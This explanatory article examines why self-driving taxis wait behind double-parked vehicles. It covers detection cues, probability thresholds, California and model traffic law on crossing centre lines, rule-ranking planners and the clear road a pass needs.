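# Why self-driving cars wait behind double-parked vehicles, and how handing control to a human fails

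## What a self-driving car does when its lane is blocked

A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving while the system is running. Several companies use these cars as taxis, called robotaxis, and many carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Most trips pass without incident, but one recurring problem is the double-parked vehicle, which is left standing in a traffic lane, usually beside a row of parked cars. A human driver who comes up behind one generally looks for a few seconds, concludes that it will not move, and goes around. Robotaxis have at times stopped behind one and stayed there, holding up the traffic behind them.

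A long queue of this kind formed on Brannan Street in San Francisco, outside Airbnb's headquarters. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, a blog post of 15 November, describes a Tesla driver's video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a single van. Waymo is the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The van had "apparently parked in lane 2", which seems to be a literal translation of the German for double parking (Herger blogs in English and German). Herger adds that a double solid line prevented the Waymos from passing.

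A camera can show the number of cars and the street but not why the cars stayed put, so the double line is only Herger's explanation. Waymo's own account of its cars counts against it. For *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal article, Bindley (2025) asked Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, about rule-breaking. Ludwick's example was almost exactly this situation. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to get past. Ludwick said, eleven months before Herger's post, that Waymos already knew to do the same.

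If Ludwick is right, the double line alone did not keep the 23 cars waiting. Perhaps oncoming traffic left no gap, or perhaps the first car's software classified the van as a vehicle waiting in traffic. Either would be enough to stop all 23, because only the first Waymo was directly behind the van, and each of the others was behind a Waymo that really was waiting in traffic. Passing also gets harder with each car that joins. At seven metres a car, a queue of 23 is about 160 metres long, and if the double line divides opposing traffic, the last car would have to drive that whole distance on the wrong side of the road. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it needs only one mistake or piece of bad luck, at the front of the queue, to explain why all 23 cars stopped.

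### Perception, prediction, planning

Engineers usually divide the work of an ADS into three stages, and the van poses a different problem at each.

The perception system uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to list the position, size and speed of each object around the car. For a double-parked vehicle, the list would include a large, stationary object in the lane ahead. It might also include details a human driver would use, such as flashing hazard lights, an open rear door or an empty driver's seat.

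The prediction system then lists what each object might do and assigns a probability to each possibility. The van may stay where it is for ten minutes, or it may pull away when the light at the end of the block turns green.

Planning generates candidate paths and speeds for the car itself, scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and picks the best. The whole cycle repeats several times a second, so a car that waits for five minutes has run the same comparison many hundreds of times, and waiting has scored best every time.

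A fault at any stage can leave the car stationary behind the van. Perception may miss the hazard lights, prediction may overestimate the chance that the van will drive off, or planning may put too heavy a penalty on crossing the line. Because the result looks the same in each case, a video of the queue reveals little about its cause. The stages need not be separate programs. Tesla uses a single "end-to-end" neural network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Such a network still has to detect the van, predict what it will do and steer accordingly, but its engineers may find it harder to tell which of these went wrong.

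### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when it asks. At Level 4, the car needs no human within set conditions and must bring itself to a stable stop if it cannot continue. A Level 5 car would not be limited to set conditions.

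Waymo's driverless cars are at Level 4. Tesla runs the same model of car as a robotaxi without a driver in Texas and Florida, but with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). A double-parked van is a smaller problem for the Bay Area cars because someone is already at the wheel.

The "set conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, defines it in a letter to Waymo as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic.

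Companies often expand or tighten these limits. In October 2026 Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of service across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo tightened its weather restrictions in April as a stopgap while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026). In November California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

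Shrinking the domain is a crude but reliable fix, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But it doesn't help with double parking, because vans stop in the lane on ordinary city streets in ordinary weather, and a robotaxi company that excluded those streets would have little left to serve. Brannan Street was inside the domain, so the cars were supposed to handle it without help.

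### The scale of driverless services in late 2026

How often such situations arise depends on how much the cars drive. Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the company's fleet in February at 3,000 vehicles, driving over four million miles a week. By the end of November the fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, all covered by the latest recalls, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company operates in 15 markets and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times its figure for May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch.

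California has the most detailed figures because a state regulator collects them. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million Waymo rides there in September and 33.3 million miles from July through September. Almost half of those miles had no rider aboard, but an empty car blocks a lane as much as a full one. The cars are also concentrated, with more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area alone, according to a Bloomberg breakdown cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The Brannan Street queue would have included less than 2% of those cars.

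Tesla is growing fast from a smaller base. It announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that the total may include supervised driving. Tesla's safety report counts 3.1 million miles without a driver between 22 January and 18 October, according to TecnoAndroid. In mid-November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Zoox and Motional run smaller American services.

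Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest operator and competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta. It had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results. That is about 21 million miles, less than Waymo drove in California alone over the same months. The total does not separate driverless kilometres from supervised ones.

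### Why rare situations add up

An edge case is a situation so rare that the developers did not adequately design, train or test the system for it. The video of the Brannan Street queue also shows a good example. A broken railway crossing gate keeps opening and closing, and a Waymo waits in front of it while other drivers steer carefully around both the car and the gate. Herger writes that the Waymo eventually turns into a parking space.

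Few people will ever meet that gate. A fleet meets something like it every day, and the reason is simple multiplication. Suppose there are *N* kinds of rare event and each occurs *r* times per mile. A fleet that drives *M* miles will meet, on average, *N* × *r* × *M* of them. Take 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per million miles, and the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February:

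1,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 4,000,000 = 4,000 events a week.

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet any particular one of these events about once a century on average, but would meet about ten of the thousand kinds every year and handle them with common sense. If Waymo's mileage has grown as fast as its fleet since February, the weekly figure is now closer to 6,000. The inputs are invented for illustration, and real events are not all equally rare.

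Double parking is common, especially in San Francisco, where a columnist complains in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo’s double parking problem is our double parking problem* that it is everywhere and that Waymos do it too. But a blocked lane can have many combinations of features, such as hazard lights, a person in the driver's seat, a solid line, a cyclist alongside or a traffic light just ahead. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 2^10, or 1,024, different situations. Some of these hardly ever occur, and a car that handles the common ones well may still fail in them.

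More driving helps engineers prepare a car for rare events, but it helps less when there are many kinds of them. At four million miles a week, a fleet meets an event that occurs once per million miles about four times a week, so engineers soon have examples to learn from. If there are instead 100,000 kinds of event, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the fleet meets 4,000 events a week but sees each kind only about once in 25 weeks. Fixing one kind after it has happened removes only a hundred-thousandth of the problem. Much therefore depends on how well the system can generalise from one odd situation to another, which mileage totals do not measure.

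The multiplication gives only an average, but events come in clusters. One van on Brannan Street held up 23 cars. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie afterwards wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". Clusters are especially likely in a fleet whose cars all run much the same software. Twenty-three human drivers behind a van would differ in patience and nerve, and one would probably pull out and show the rest that it could be done.

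### The four options

A car that finds its lane blocked can wait, go around, take another route or ask a human.

Waiting is the natural default because a stationary car on a slow street seldom injures anyone, and the vehicle ahead often moves. But the longer the car waits, the more it delays other people. One regular rider told Bindley about being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture from it, and Ludwick conceded that overly passive vehicles become disruptive.

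Going around the obstacle clears the street, but it may take the car over a line it should not normally cross and into the path of oncoming traffic. The obstacle also hides whatever is behind it. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A car that starts to pass and then stops can also block the street more than if it had waited. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos sit behind an Amazon van while a third, coming the other way, has stopped partway through passing the van, with a fourth stuck behind it.

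A car can take another route only if there is a turn before the obstacle, so a car already in the middle of the block with traffic close behind it cannot reroute. Rerouting is most useful to cars that have not yet reached the block, provided they receive a warning. The length of the Brannan Street queue suggests that the cars received no warning, or received one only after most of them had entered the block.

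The remaining option is human help. In a Level 2 or Level 3 car, it comes from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so no one inside can take over. Driverless services rely on remote assistants, who answer questions sent by the car or suggest a path while the ADS still does the driving. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California stopped for such help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles.

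When neither works, someone has to come to the car. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco after two of them apparently touched, and a Waymo employee came out to deal with them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*. Sometimes the drivers stuck behind step in. When six Waymos stalled at a freeway on-ramp in the city in April 2024, other drivers got out and moved the traffic cones to get past, California Insider reports.

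## Telling a double-parked vehicle from one waiting in traffic

Driving around an obstacle makes sense only if the obstacle is going to stay there. For the first several seconds, a car behind a stopped van cannot easily tell whether it is unloading parcels and will stay, or is queuing for a traffic light and will move on. In either case the van is stationary, fills the lane, and shows little more than its rear doors.

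To tell whether a stopped van is double-parked or waiting in traffic, a self-driving car usually needs to see what is in front of the van, but the van blocks its view. *Detecting blocking objects* (Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp, 2021), a patent belonging to the robotaxi company Zoox, gives the example of a car that comes up behind a vehicle stopped in a long line of traffic. The car's sensors cannot detect most of the line. Because the light is green and the junction is 100 metres ahead, the vehicle looks as if it has broken down or parked. A red light doesn't settle the question either, because a driver can double-park just short of one.

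Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp call a vehicle "blocking" if traffic could move were it not there. They concede that a blocking vehicle often differs from other stopped vehicles only in how long it stays stopped. A vehicle letting a passenger out and one whose driver has gone inside to deliver furniture look much the same after five seconds, so the self-driving car has to predict how long the vehicle will stay.

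### Fixed waiting times

The simplest method is to time how long the vehicle ahead has been stopped. In November 2007 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race in which 11 driverless vehicles shared the streets of a disused air base in California with human-driven cars. The driverless vehicles often stalled, so each team's vehicle needed a way to get past stalled rivals.

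Boss, the winning entry from Carnegie Mellon University, used several timers, described in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, 2008). If a vehicle blocked the way out of an intersection when it was Boss's turn to go, Boss waited 15 seconds and then looked for another route. If there was none, it planned a path around the "presumed-dead vehicle". Boss ignored any apparent road blockage that its sensors had detected for less than about five seconds. It abandoned its current goal if it had made less than 10 metres of progress in 90 seconds, and drove to a random spot nearby if it had moved less than a metre in five minutes.

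Stanford's Junior, which came second, worked similarly. Montemerlo (2008) describes how Junior queued behind a robot that had broken down at the entrance to a parking area, waited for a set time, and then passed it slowly on the left. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reports that where the race rules allowed passing, MIT's Talos waited 10 seconds behind a stationary vehicle before passing became an option.

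These rules suited a course where a vehicle that stood still for long had probably failed, but they would work badly in a city. Junior could not handle traffic lights. A red light can last a minute, four times as long as Boss waited at an intersection and six times as long as Talos did. With a timer that short, a car would pull out around ordinary queues. Lengthening the timer to outlast the light would keep the car behind every parked van for more than a minute. Montemerlo also doubted that the race had tested the point properly, because the organisers kept pausing robots to clear traffic jams.

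Ten years later, self-driving cars were on real streets but still had trouble. CleanTechnica's *Taco Truck Stumps GM/Cruise Self-Driving Car During San Francisco Media Demonstrations* (2017) quotes a Reuters report on a journalist's 15-minute ride through San Francisco in a car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The car got past many double-parked vehicles but had difficulty with some, and it could not handle a taco truck. A person can often tell at a glance that a truck selling lunch will stay parked, without timing how long it has been stopped.

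### The cues

Hazard lights are probably the best single cue, since drivers switch them on to show that they have stopped. But they are off for part of each flash, so a single camera image may miss them. *An Attention-based Recurrent Convolutional Network for Vehicle Taillight Recognition* (Lee, Tagawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses sequences of images to recognise brake lights and turn signals. If another car hides one side of the vehicle, the one visible hazard light looks like a turn signal, which would suggest that the driver is about to move. Steady brake lights usually mean that someone is pressing the brake pedal.

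Open doors and people carrying goods are also strong evidence that a vehicle is double-parked. Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp's list of cues includes whether a person leaves the vehicle and returns to it. This is more informative than whether someone is nearby, because there are usually people near vehicles on a city street. These people are also a hazard to a passing car, and Waymo (2021) mentions double-parked vehicles "whose riders can hop out at any second".

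Some types of vehicle are more likely than others to be double-parked. Delivery trucks double-park often, as Cruise's engineers noted in a blog post summarised in VentureBeat's *Here's how Cruise's autonomous cars navigate double-parked cars*. Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp suggest using a vehicle's height, the logo on its side or a pizza sign on its roof as clues. Motional, another robotaxi company, uses a second vision network to identify vehicles such as police cars from their markings and flashing lights. Emergency vehicles often stop in the lane, and Cruise's *How we're improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* reports a design change to stop the company's cars from getting stuck behind them. But a delivery van also spends much of its day in ordinary traffic, so its type alone is weak evidence that it is double-parked.

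Other cues come from the road. A van with 30 metres of empty lane in front of it is not queuing behind anyone. The van may hide that gap from cameras and lidar, but radar reflections sometimes travel under a vehicle or bounce off a wall, and Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp propose treating any faint, unexplained reflection as a sign that something is there. The traffic light helps too. Software from the start-up drive.ai could recognise that a car stopped at a green light might have stalled, according to Popular Science's *Everything self-driving cars calculate before changing lanes*. Distance to the junction is also useful, because a vehicle stopped 80 metres from the line with nothing in between is less likely to be waiting for the light than one stopped five metres away. Cruise also lists the vehicle's distance from the edge of the road and how scarce parking is nearby.

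Other drivers' behaviour is useful because some of them can see what the car cannot. If they go around the stopped vehicle, it is probably parked. But the car has to count the right vehicles. Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp imagine a scene with two cars parked in another lane and one car that has just passed the stopped vehicle. The share of traffic passing is a third if all three cars count, but 100% if only those in the car's own lane do, though that figure is based on one driver.

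How long a vehicle has been stopped still matters, and Cruise's engineers included it, according to Digital Trends' *How Cruise Self-Driving Cars Navigate Double-Parked Vehicles*, but its meaning depends on the other cues. Forty seconds without movement is normal at a red light but strong evidence that the vehicle is staying if the light is green and the lane ahead is clear.

### Fixed rules and probabilities

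Two patent filings from early 2018 describe different ways of combining these cues. They show what the inventors thought worth protecting, but not what any company's cars used then or use now.

Warshauer-Baker and Weinstein-Raun (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Movement Around Stationary Vehicles*, US patent application 2018/0224860, describe a procedure for General Motors. The system first checks that the vehicle ahead is stationary, in one version by comparing five distance readings in a row. It then asks a series of questions and stops at the first "yes":

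1. Are the hazard lights on? If so, the vehicle is double-parked.
2. Is nearby traffic moving at or above a set speed? If so, it is double-parked.
3. Is the vehicle at a red light? If so, it is not double-parked.
4. Is it at a stop sign? If so, it is not double-parked.
5. Is it behind another vehicle? If so, it is not double-parked.
6. Has it moved in the past few minutes? If so, it is not double-parked.

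If every answer is "no", the system treats the vehicle as double-parked, plans a path around it, and checks that the path is clear. If the system decides that the vehicle is not double-parked, it stays put and keeps monitoring.

The procedure is easy to follow and check, but it makes some predictable mistakes. Suppose a car is waiting at a red arrow in a left-turn lane while traffic flows past in the next lane. The system answers "yes" to the second question before it checks the signal, so it classifies the waiting car as parked. If two vans are parked one behind the other, without hazard lights, on a street with no moving traffic, the system will wait for as long as both stay there, because the rear van is behind another vehicle. A single van that has just pulled up on the same street would make the self-driving car wait several minutes, because the van has moved recently. Warshauer-Baker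 and Weinstein-Raun allow for a different order of questions, or for a score that combines all the cues.

In Zoox's patent, US 10,955,851, Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp cite the General Motors application and argue against fixed rules in general. They test a rule that treats a vehicle as blocking if it is more than 15 metres from the junction and has not moved during a long green light. The rule works for a broken-down car but fails for the hidden line of cars described earlier. Engineers could add more conditions, but each one would require more programming and testing.

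They propose instead a model that learns from labelled examples and produces a probability. One version adds up the results of many small decision trees. In their illustration, one tree adds or subtracts 1.63, another adds or subtracts 0.76, and a positive total indicates a blocking vehicle. The total is 2.39 if both results are positive, and 0.87 if only the larger one is. One contrary cue therefore lowers the system's confidence but doesn't decide the matter alone, whereas a single "yes" does in General Motors' list. When confidence is too low either way, the car may ask a remote human.

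Cruise's published account is closer to Zoox's patent than to the application from Cruise's own parent company, which is a good reason not to treat patents as descriptions of working cars. According to VentureBeat, Cruise used a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier sensor data, so its confidence can build as the car approaches and waits. The engineers did not publish how often the network was wrong, so the account is better evidence of the design than of how well it worked.

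### A worked example

A small calculation shows how such confidence builds up. It uses invented numbers and treats the cues as independent, meaning that among double-parked vehicles, and likewise among waiting ones, the presence of one cue doesn't change the probability of the other.

If 10% of the stationary vehicles a car meets in its lane are double-parked, the odds that any given one is double-parked are 1 to 9. Each new cue multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the cue appears with double-parked vehicles than with waiting ones. In this example, hazard lights have a ratio of 50, and thirty seconds without movement has a ratio of 8.

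- Hazard lights alone: 1/9 × 50 = 5.6, a probability of about 85%.
- Thirty seconds alone: 1/9 × 8 = 0.89, about 47%.
- Both: 1/9 × 50 × 8 = 44, about 98%.

If a self-driving car has waited half a minute behind a stopped vehicle and has no other evidence, the vehicle is about as likely to be double-parked as waiting in traffic. Whether its hazard lights are on is much stronger evidence than the length of the wait.

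The planner still needs a threshold, a probability above which it will consider going around. To see what the threshold does to the wait, suppose the ratio for stillness doubles every ten seconds, which gives the same 8 at thirty seconds. The waits are then:

| Probability required | Hazard lights flashing | Hazard lights hidden from view |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 95% | 18 seconds | 74 seconds |
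| 99% | 42 seconds | 98 seconds |
| 99.9% | 75 seconds | 131 seconds |

A self-driving car that must be 99% sure the vehicle ahead is double-parked waits about half a minute longer than one that must be 90% sure, and raising the threshold to 99.9% adds about another half minute. If half of double-parked drivers use their hazard lights and 1% of waiting drivers do, seeing the lights on shortens the wait by about 56 seconds at every threshold, and seeing them off lengthens it by about ten seconds.

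The result also depends on where the car is. According to Cruise, a car is 24 times as likely to meet a double-parked car in downtown San Francisco as in the suburbs. That figure measures encounters, not the share of stopped vehicles that are double-parked. But if the starting odds that a stopped vehicle is double-parked fell by the same factor, flashing hazard lights would raise the probability in a suburb to only about 19%.

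Real cues are not independent, so this arithmetic can mislead. Drivers at the back of a sudden traffic jam sometimes switch on their hazard lights to warn the cars behind, and they may then stand still for a long time. Suppose that, among vehicles with their hazard lights on, thirty seconds of stillness is only twice as likely for the double-parked ones as for the others. The combined probability drops from 98% to 92%, and the car would be wrong almost four times as often as the 98% figure implies. Counting the same evidence repeatedly is worse, because a system that treated the hazard lights as new evidence in every camera image would put the probability of double-parking close to 100% within a second. The steady doubling also fails at a red light, where stillness is little evidence of double-parking until the light changes.

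### The two errors

A self-driving car can mistake a vehicle waiting in traffic for a double-parked one, or make the opposite error. The first error is more dangerous because the car pulls out, often into the oncoming lane, and finds a line of vehicles where it expected a gap to return to. It may also encounter whatever the stopped vehicle was waiting for, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of it.

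At the Urban Challenge, Cornell's robot Skynet came up behind three vehicles at an intersection, Fletcher and colleagues report. The first was a robot that was apparently making no progress, and behind it were the organisers' chase car and a third vehicle. Skynet waited, then pulled out to pass all three. Another robot then turned into the street and came towards it. The organisers paused both robots and let the oncoming one through, but Skynet calculated that it could not get back into its own lane, so it pulled over to the kerb on the wrong side and waited. When a second robot arrived from the same direction, its chase driver had to mount the kerb to get by. Skynet had correctly identified the robot at the front as stuck, but the car directly ahead of Skynet was only waiting, so Skynet had to pass three vehicles to get around the stuck one.

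Junior made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it began to pull alongside a car waiting at a stop sign. The other car had stopped towards the right of a wide lane, and Junior did not register it as being in the lane. Montemerlo thought the incident showed how hard it is for a robot to tell a car at a stop sign from one parked at the roadside.

Even a correct judgement can go out of date during the pass. Later in the race Skynet stalled, and Talos pulled out to go around it. As Talos cut back in, Skynet suddenly moved forward and the two touched, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*. Talos's software sorted objects into static and moving obstacles without identifying which were vehicles. It generally treated anything slower than 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h, as static, so it could class a car that was just pulling away as a static obstacle. Fletcher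 and colleagues list the failures to detect slow-moving vehicles and to anticipate another vehicle's intent among the causes of the collision.

Waiting needlessly behind a parked van mostly costs time, so how sure the car should be before it passes depends on how much worse it is to pass a queue. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is double-parked, passing is the better choice when

*p* × (cost of waiting needlessly) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of passing a queue).

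If passing a queue is 19 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the threshold is 95%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. A cautious company will choose a high number, and for one car on a quiet street that is reasonable. But the cost of waiting is not fixed. During the 98 seconds that a 99% threshold can require in the example, other vehicles arrive behind the car, and the delay to each of them adds to the cost. (How much clear road a pass needs is a separate matter, and even certainty that the van has parked does not make a pass safe.)

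### Why cars at the back of a queue cannot see the cause

On Brannan Street, 22 of the 23 Waymos were behind another Waymo. Applying General Motors' fifth question would correctly class the Waymo ahead as not double-parked. Each of the 22 could classify the vehicle ahead correctly and still remain stopped.

Other drivers' behaviour is normally a helpful cue, but here it is misleading. Suppose the fifth car in the queue can see the van's hazard lights over the roofs and has reached the 98% probability from the earlier example. If its software halves the odds for each of the four cars ahead that has not gone around, the probability falls to about 74%, below every threshold in the table. But the four cars are not independent evidence, because the first is waiting for the van and the other three are waiting for the first.

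A stopped robotaxi is also hard to interpret. It may be waiting in traffic, or it may itself be blocking the lane, as two Waymos are in a photograph published by Gazetteer SF. Seeing someone get out and walk away would settle the question, but that can't happen if the car is empty. People have the same difficulty. When two Cruise cars stopped near Sacramento and Leavenworth streets in San Francisco, it was unclear whether both had a problem or the second was stuck behind the first, according to Popular Science's *Self-driving cars keep causing traffic jams in San Francisco*.

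Cars from one company could share sensor data, an option human drivers lack. Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp suggest that one vehicle could use another's data to fill in what it cannot see, so the last car in the line could detect the van at the front. It would need the raw observations, such as the hazard lights and the open door, and not only the first car's classification of the van. If the first car has misclassified the van as waiting traffic, sharing only that classification would spread the error to the other 22 cars.

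## Deciding whether it is safe and legal to go around

After a self-driving car correctly classifies a van as double-parked, it still has to decide whether passing is legal and whether there is enough room. On a street with one lane each way, passing usually means driving in the oncoming lane, and sometimes crossing a double line to get there. State laws on this differ.

### What the law allows

California's ban on crossing double yellow lines has no exception for obstructions, however long they last. Under *Section 21460* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), a driver "shall not drive to the left of the lines" except to turn left, to make a U-turn, or where signs mark off-centre lanes. If the line on the driver's side is broken, the driver may cross to pass other vehicles.

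Even where there is no double line, California law does not clearly allow a driver to cross the middle of the road to pass a parked van. *Section 21650* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) requires vehicles to keep to the right half of the road, with some exceptions. One covers passing a vehicle "proceeding in the same direction", but a parked van is not proceeding. Another covers a right half closed for construction or repair. A third applies when the roadway "is not of sufficient width". A lawyer could argue that the van makes the roadway too narrow, although the phrase more naturally describes the road itself than an obstruction on it. On the strictest reading, a driver who crosses the middle of a two-way street to get around a van breaks the law whatever the markings. If a court did treat the van as "proceeding", it would probably apply *Vehicle Code section 21751*, which on a two-lane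 road requires the left side to be "clearly visible and free of oncoming traffic" for far enough to complete the pass.

The wording of California's obstruction rule weakens the argument Waymo's Ludwick made to Bindley that the rule can conflict with the ban on crossing double lines. In FindLaw's copy of the California code, a driver may not stop so as to block normal traffic unless the stop is "necessary for safe operation or in compliance with law". A car that waits behind a van because a double line forbids passing is arguably stopping in compliance with law. On that reading, the two rules don't conflict, and both favour waiting. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* also favours waiting, as it tells drivers to cross double yellow lines because of a blocked lane only when signs instruct them to. Most people would go around, and a court might well excuse it, but the text of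 California's code gives it little support.

The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that states can adopt or adapt, gives nearly the opposite answer. In the 2000 edition, reproduced by the NCUTCD, a US committee on road signs and markings, section 11-301 lets a driver cross the centre when "an obstruction exists making it necessary", provided the driver yields to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. For a driver in that position, section 11-307 lifts the ban on driving to the left in no-passing zones, and section 11-306 lifts the limits on doing so near hilltops, curves and intersections. New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law has a similar exception for obstructions in *Drive on right side of roadway; exceptions*.

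The word "necessary" is still ambiguous because the section sets no time after which waiting stops being a reasonable alternative. If the van's driver will be back in two minutes, the car behind could wait, so passing may not be necessary. The forecast of how long the van will stay therefore affects whether passing is legal as well as whether it is worthwhile.

A company that operates in many states can store a different rule for each or apply the strictest one everywhere, but the strictest rule would make its cars wait in places where the law lets them go. In California, the January 2025 version of the Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* requires the human test driver to obey the Vehicle Code except when safety requires otherwise. But saving three minutes is not a safety reason to cross a double line, and the exception doesn't apply to a driverless taxi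 because it has no test driver.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Engineers have to turn these legal and practical considerations into something that a planner can compute. One approach is to put the rules in order of importance and choose the path that breaks only the least important ones. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, used six rules for driving along a road:

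1. Do not collide.
2. Do not cross a solid lane line.
3. Do not cross a dashed lane line.
4. Be aligned with the lane by the end of the planning period.
5. Drive at 2 metres per second or more.
6. Drive at 15 metres per second or less.

Each candidate path gets a rank, and the lowest number is best. With *N* rules, the rank is 1 plus 2^(*N* − *i*) for every rule *i* that the path breaks. Breaking a rule therefore always costs more than breaking all the rules below it together. For a car that meets a stationary vehicle, the main choices come out as follows, if each breaks only the rule shown:

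| Choice | Rule broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pass without leaving the lane | None | 1 |
| Stop | 5 (minimum speed) | 3 |
| Cross a dashed line | 3 | 9 |
| Cross a solid line | 2 | 17 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 33 |

Checking every combination of six rules could take 64 optimisations. Veer and colleagues avoided this by converting the rules' ranking into a single score. Satisfying the solid-line rule is worth about 32.8 points, more than the 30.5 or so for satisfying all four rules below it. In the simulations, their planner scored 7,776 rough paths, refined the best one, and finished in about a tenth of a second.

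In one of their test scenes, a double-parked vehicle leaves enough space for the car to squeeze past inside its own lane, so the planner breaks no rule. Another scene, "Stop instead of overtake", is closer to the blocked street. A stationary vehicle fills the lane, the car is moving slowly enough to stop in time, and the planner stops it. Another vehicle occupies the next lane, but an empty lane would make no difference, because the table ranks stopping third and crossing even a dashed line ninth.

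A planner with this ranking would wait behind a double-parked van indefinitely, even when working correctly, because the rank depends on which rules the next few moves would break, not on how long the car has already waited. The problem would be harder on real streets. In these road scenes, all the traffic moves in one direction and the solid line marks the edge of the road, so the planner never has to consider driving towards oncoming cars.

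Engineers could add a rule against staying stopped behind a parked vehicle for more than, say, a minute, and rank it above the rules on lane lines. The planner would then need to track how long the car had waited, and someone would have to choose the time limit. Veer and colleagues describe an alternative, a weighted sum of penalties. If crossing a solid line adds a penalty of 60 points and each further second of waiting adds one, the car should cross when the predicted remaining wait exceeds a minute. Weights allow this trade-off, but they are harder to interpret and tune than ranked rules, and badly chosen weights could let enough saved time outweigh a real risk of collision.

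*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) combines a planner based on such a ranking with a network trained on human driving, and gives the rules more influence in scenes unlike the training data. This should make the car more predictable in unfamiliar situations. It could also make the car more likely to stay behind an unusual obstruction, if the rules still rank stopping above crossing a line.

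### How much clear road a pass needs

Whether a car can pass safely depends partly on how far it must drive in the oncoming lane. Suppose it has stopped 10 metres behind an 8-metre truck. Before it is back in its lane, it must cover those 10 metres, the length of the truck, another 10 metres beyond it, and its own length of 5 metres. A cautious estimate is that the car drives all 33 metres in the oncoming lane.

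From rest, at a gentle acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, this takes

√(2 × 33 ÷ 1.5) = 6.6 seconds.

An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 89 metres in that time. For the passing car to be back in its lane two seconds before the other arrives, it needs about 116 metres of clear road beyond the point where the pass ends. The pass itself covers 33 metres, so the total is about 149 metres from where the car starts.

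The result changes considerably with the assumptions, though the two-second margin is the same throughout:

| Situation | Time in the oncoming lane | Clear road needed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.6 seconds | 149 metres |
| Faster start, at 2.5 m/s² | 5.1 seconds | 129 metres |
| Speed limited to 11 mph beside the truck | 8.3 seconds | 171 metres |
| Oncoming car at 40 mph | 6.6 seconds | 187 metres |
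| Fifth car in a queue, speed limited to 22 mph | 9.4 seconds | 214 metres |

Accelerating harder means the car needs 20 metres less clear road, but it is doing almost 29 mph by the end of the pass, and someone may step out from in front of the truck. Driving past slowly is safer for that person but exposes the car to oncoming traffic for longer. The fifth car in a queue might have to wait even though the first had room to pass.

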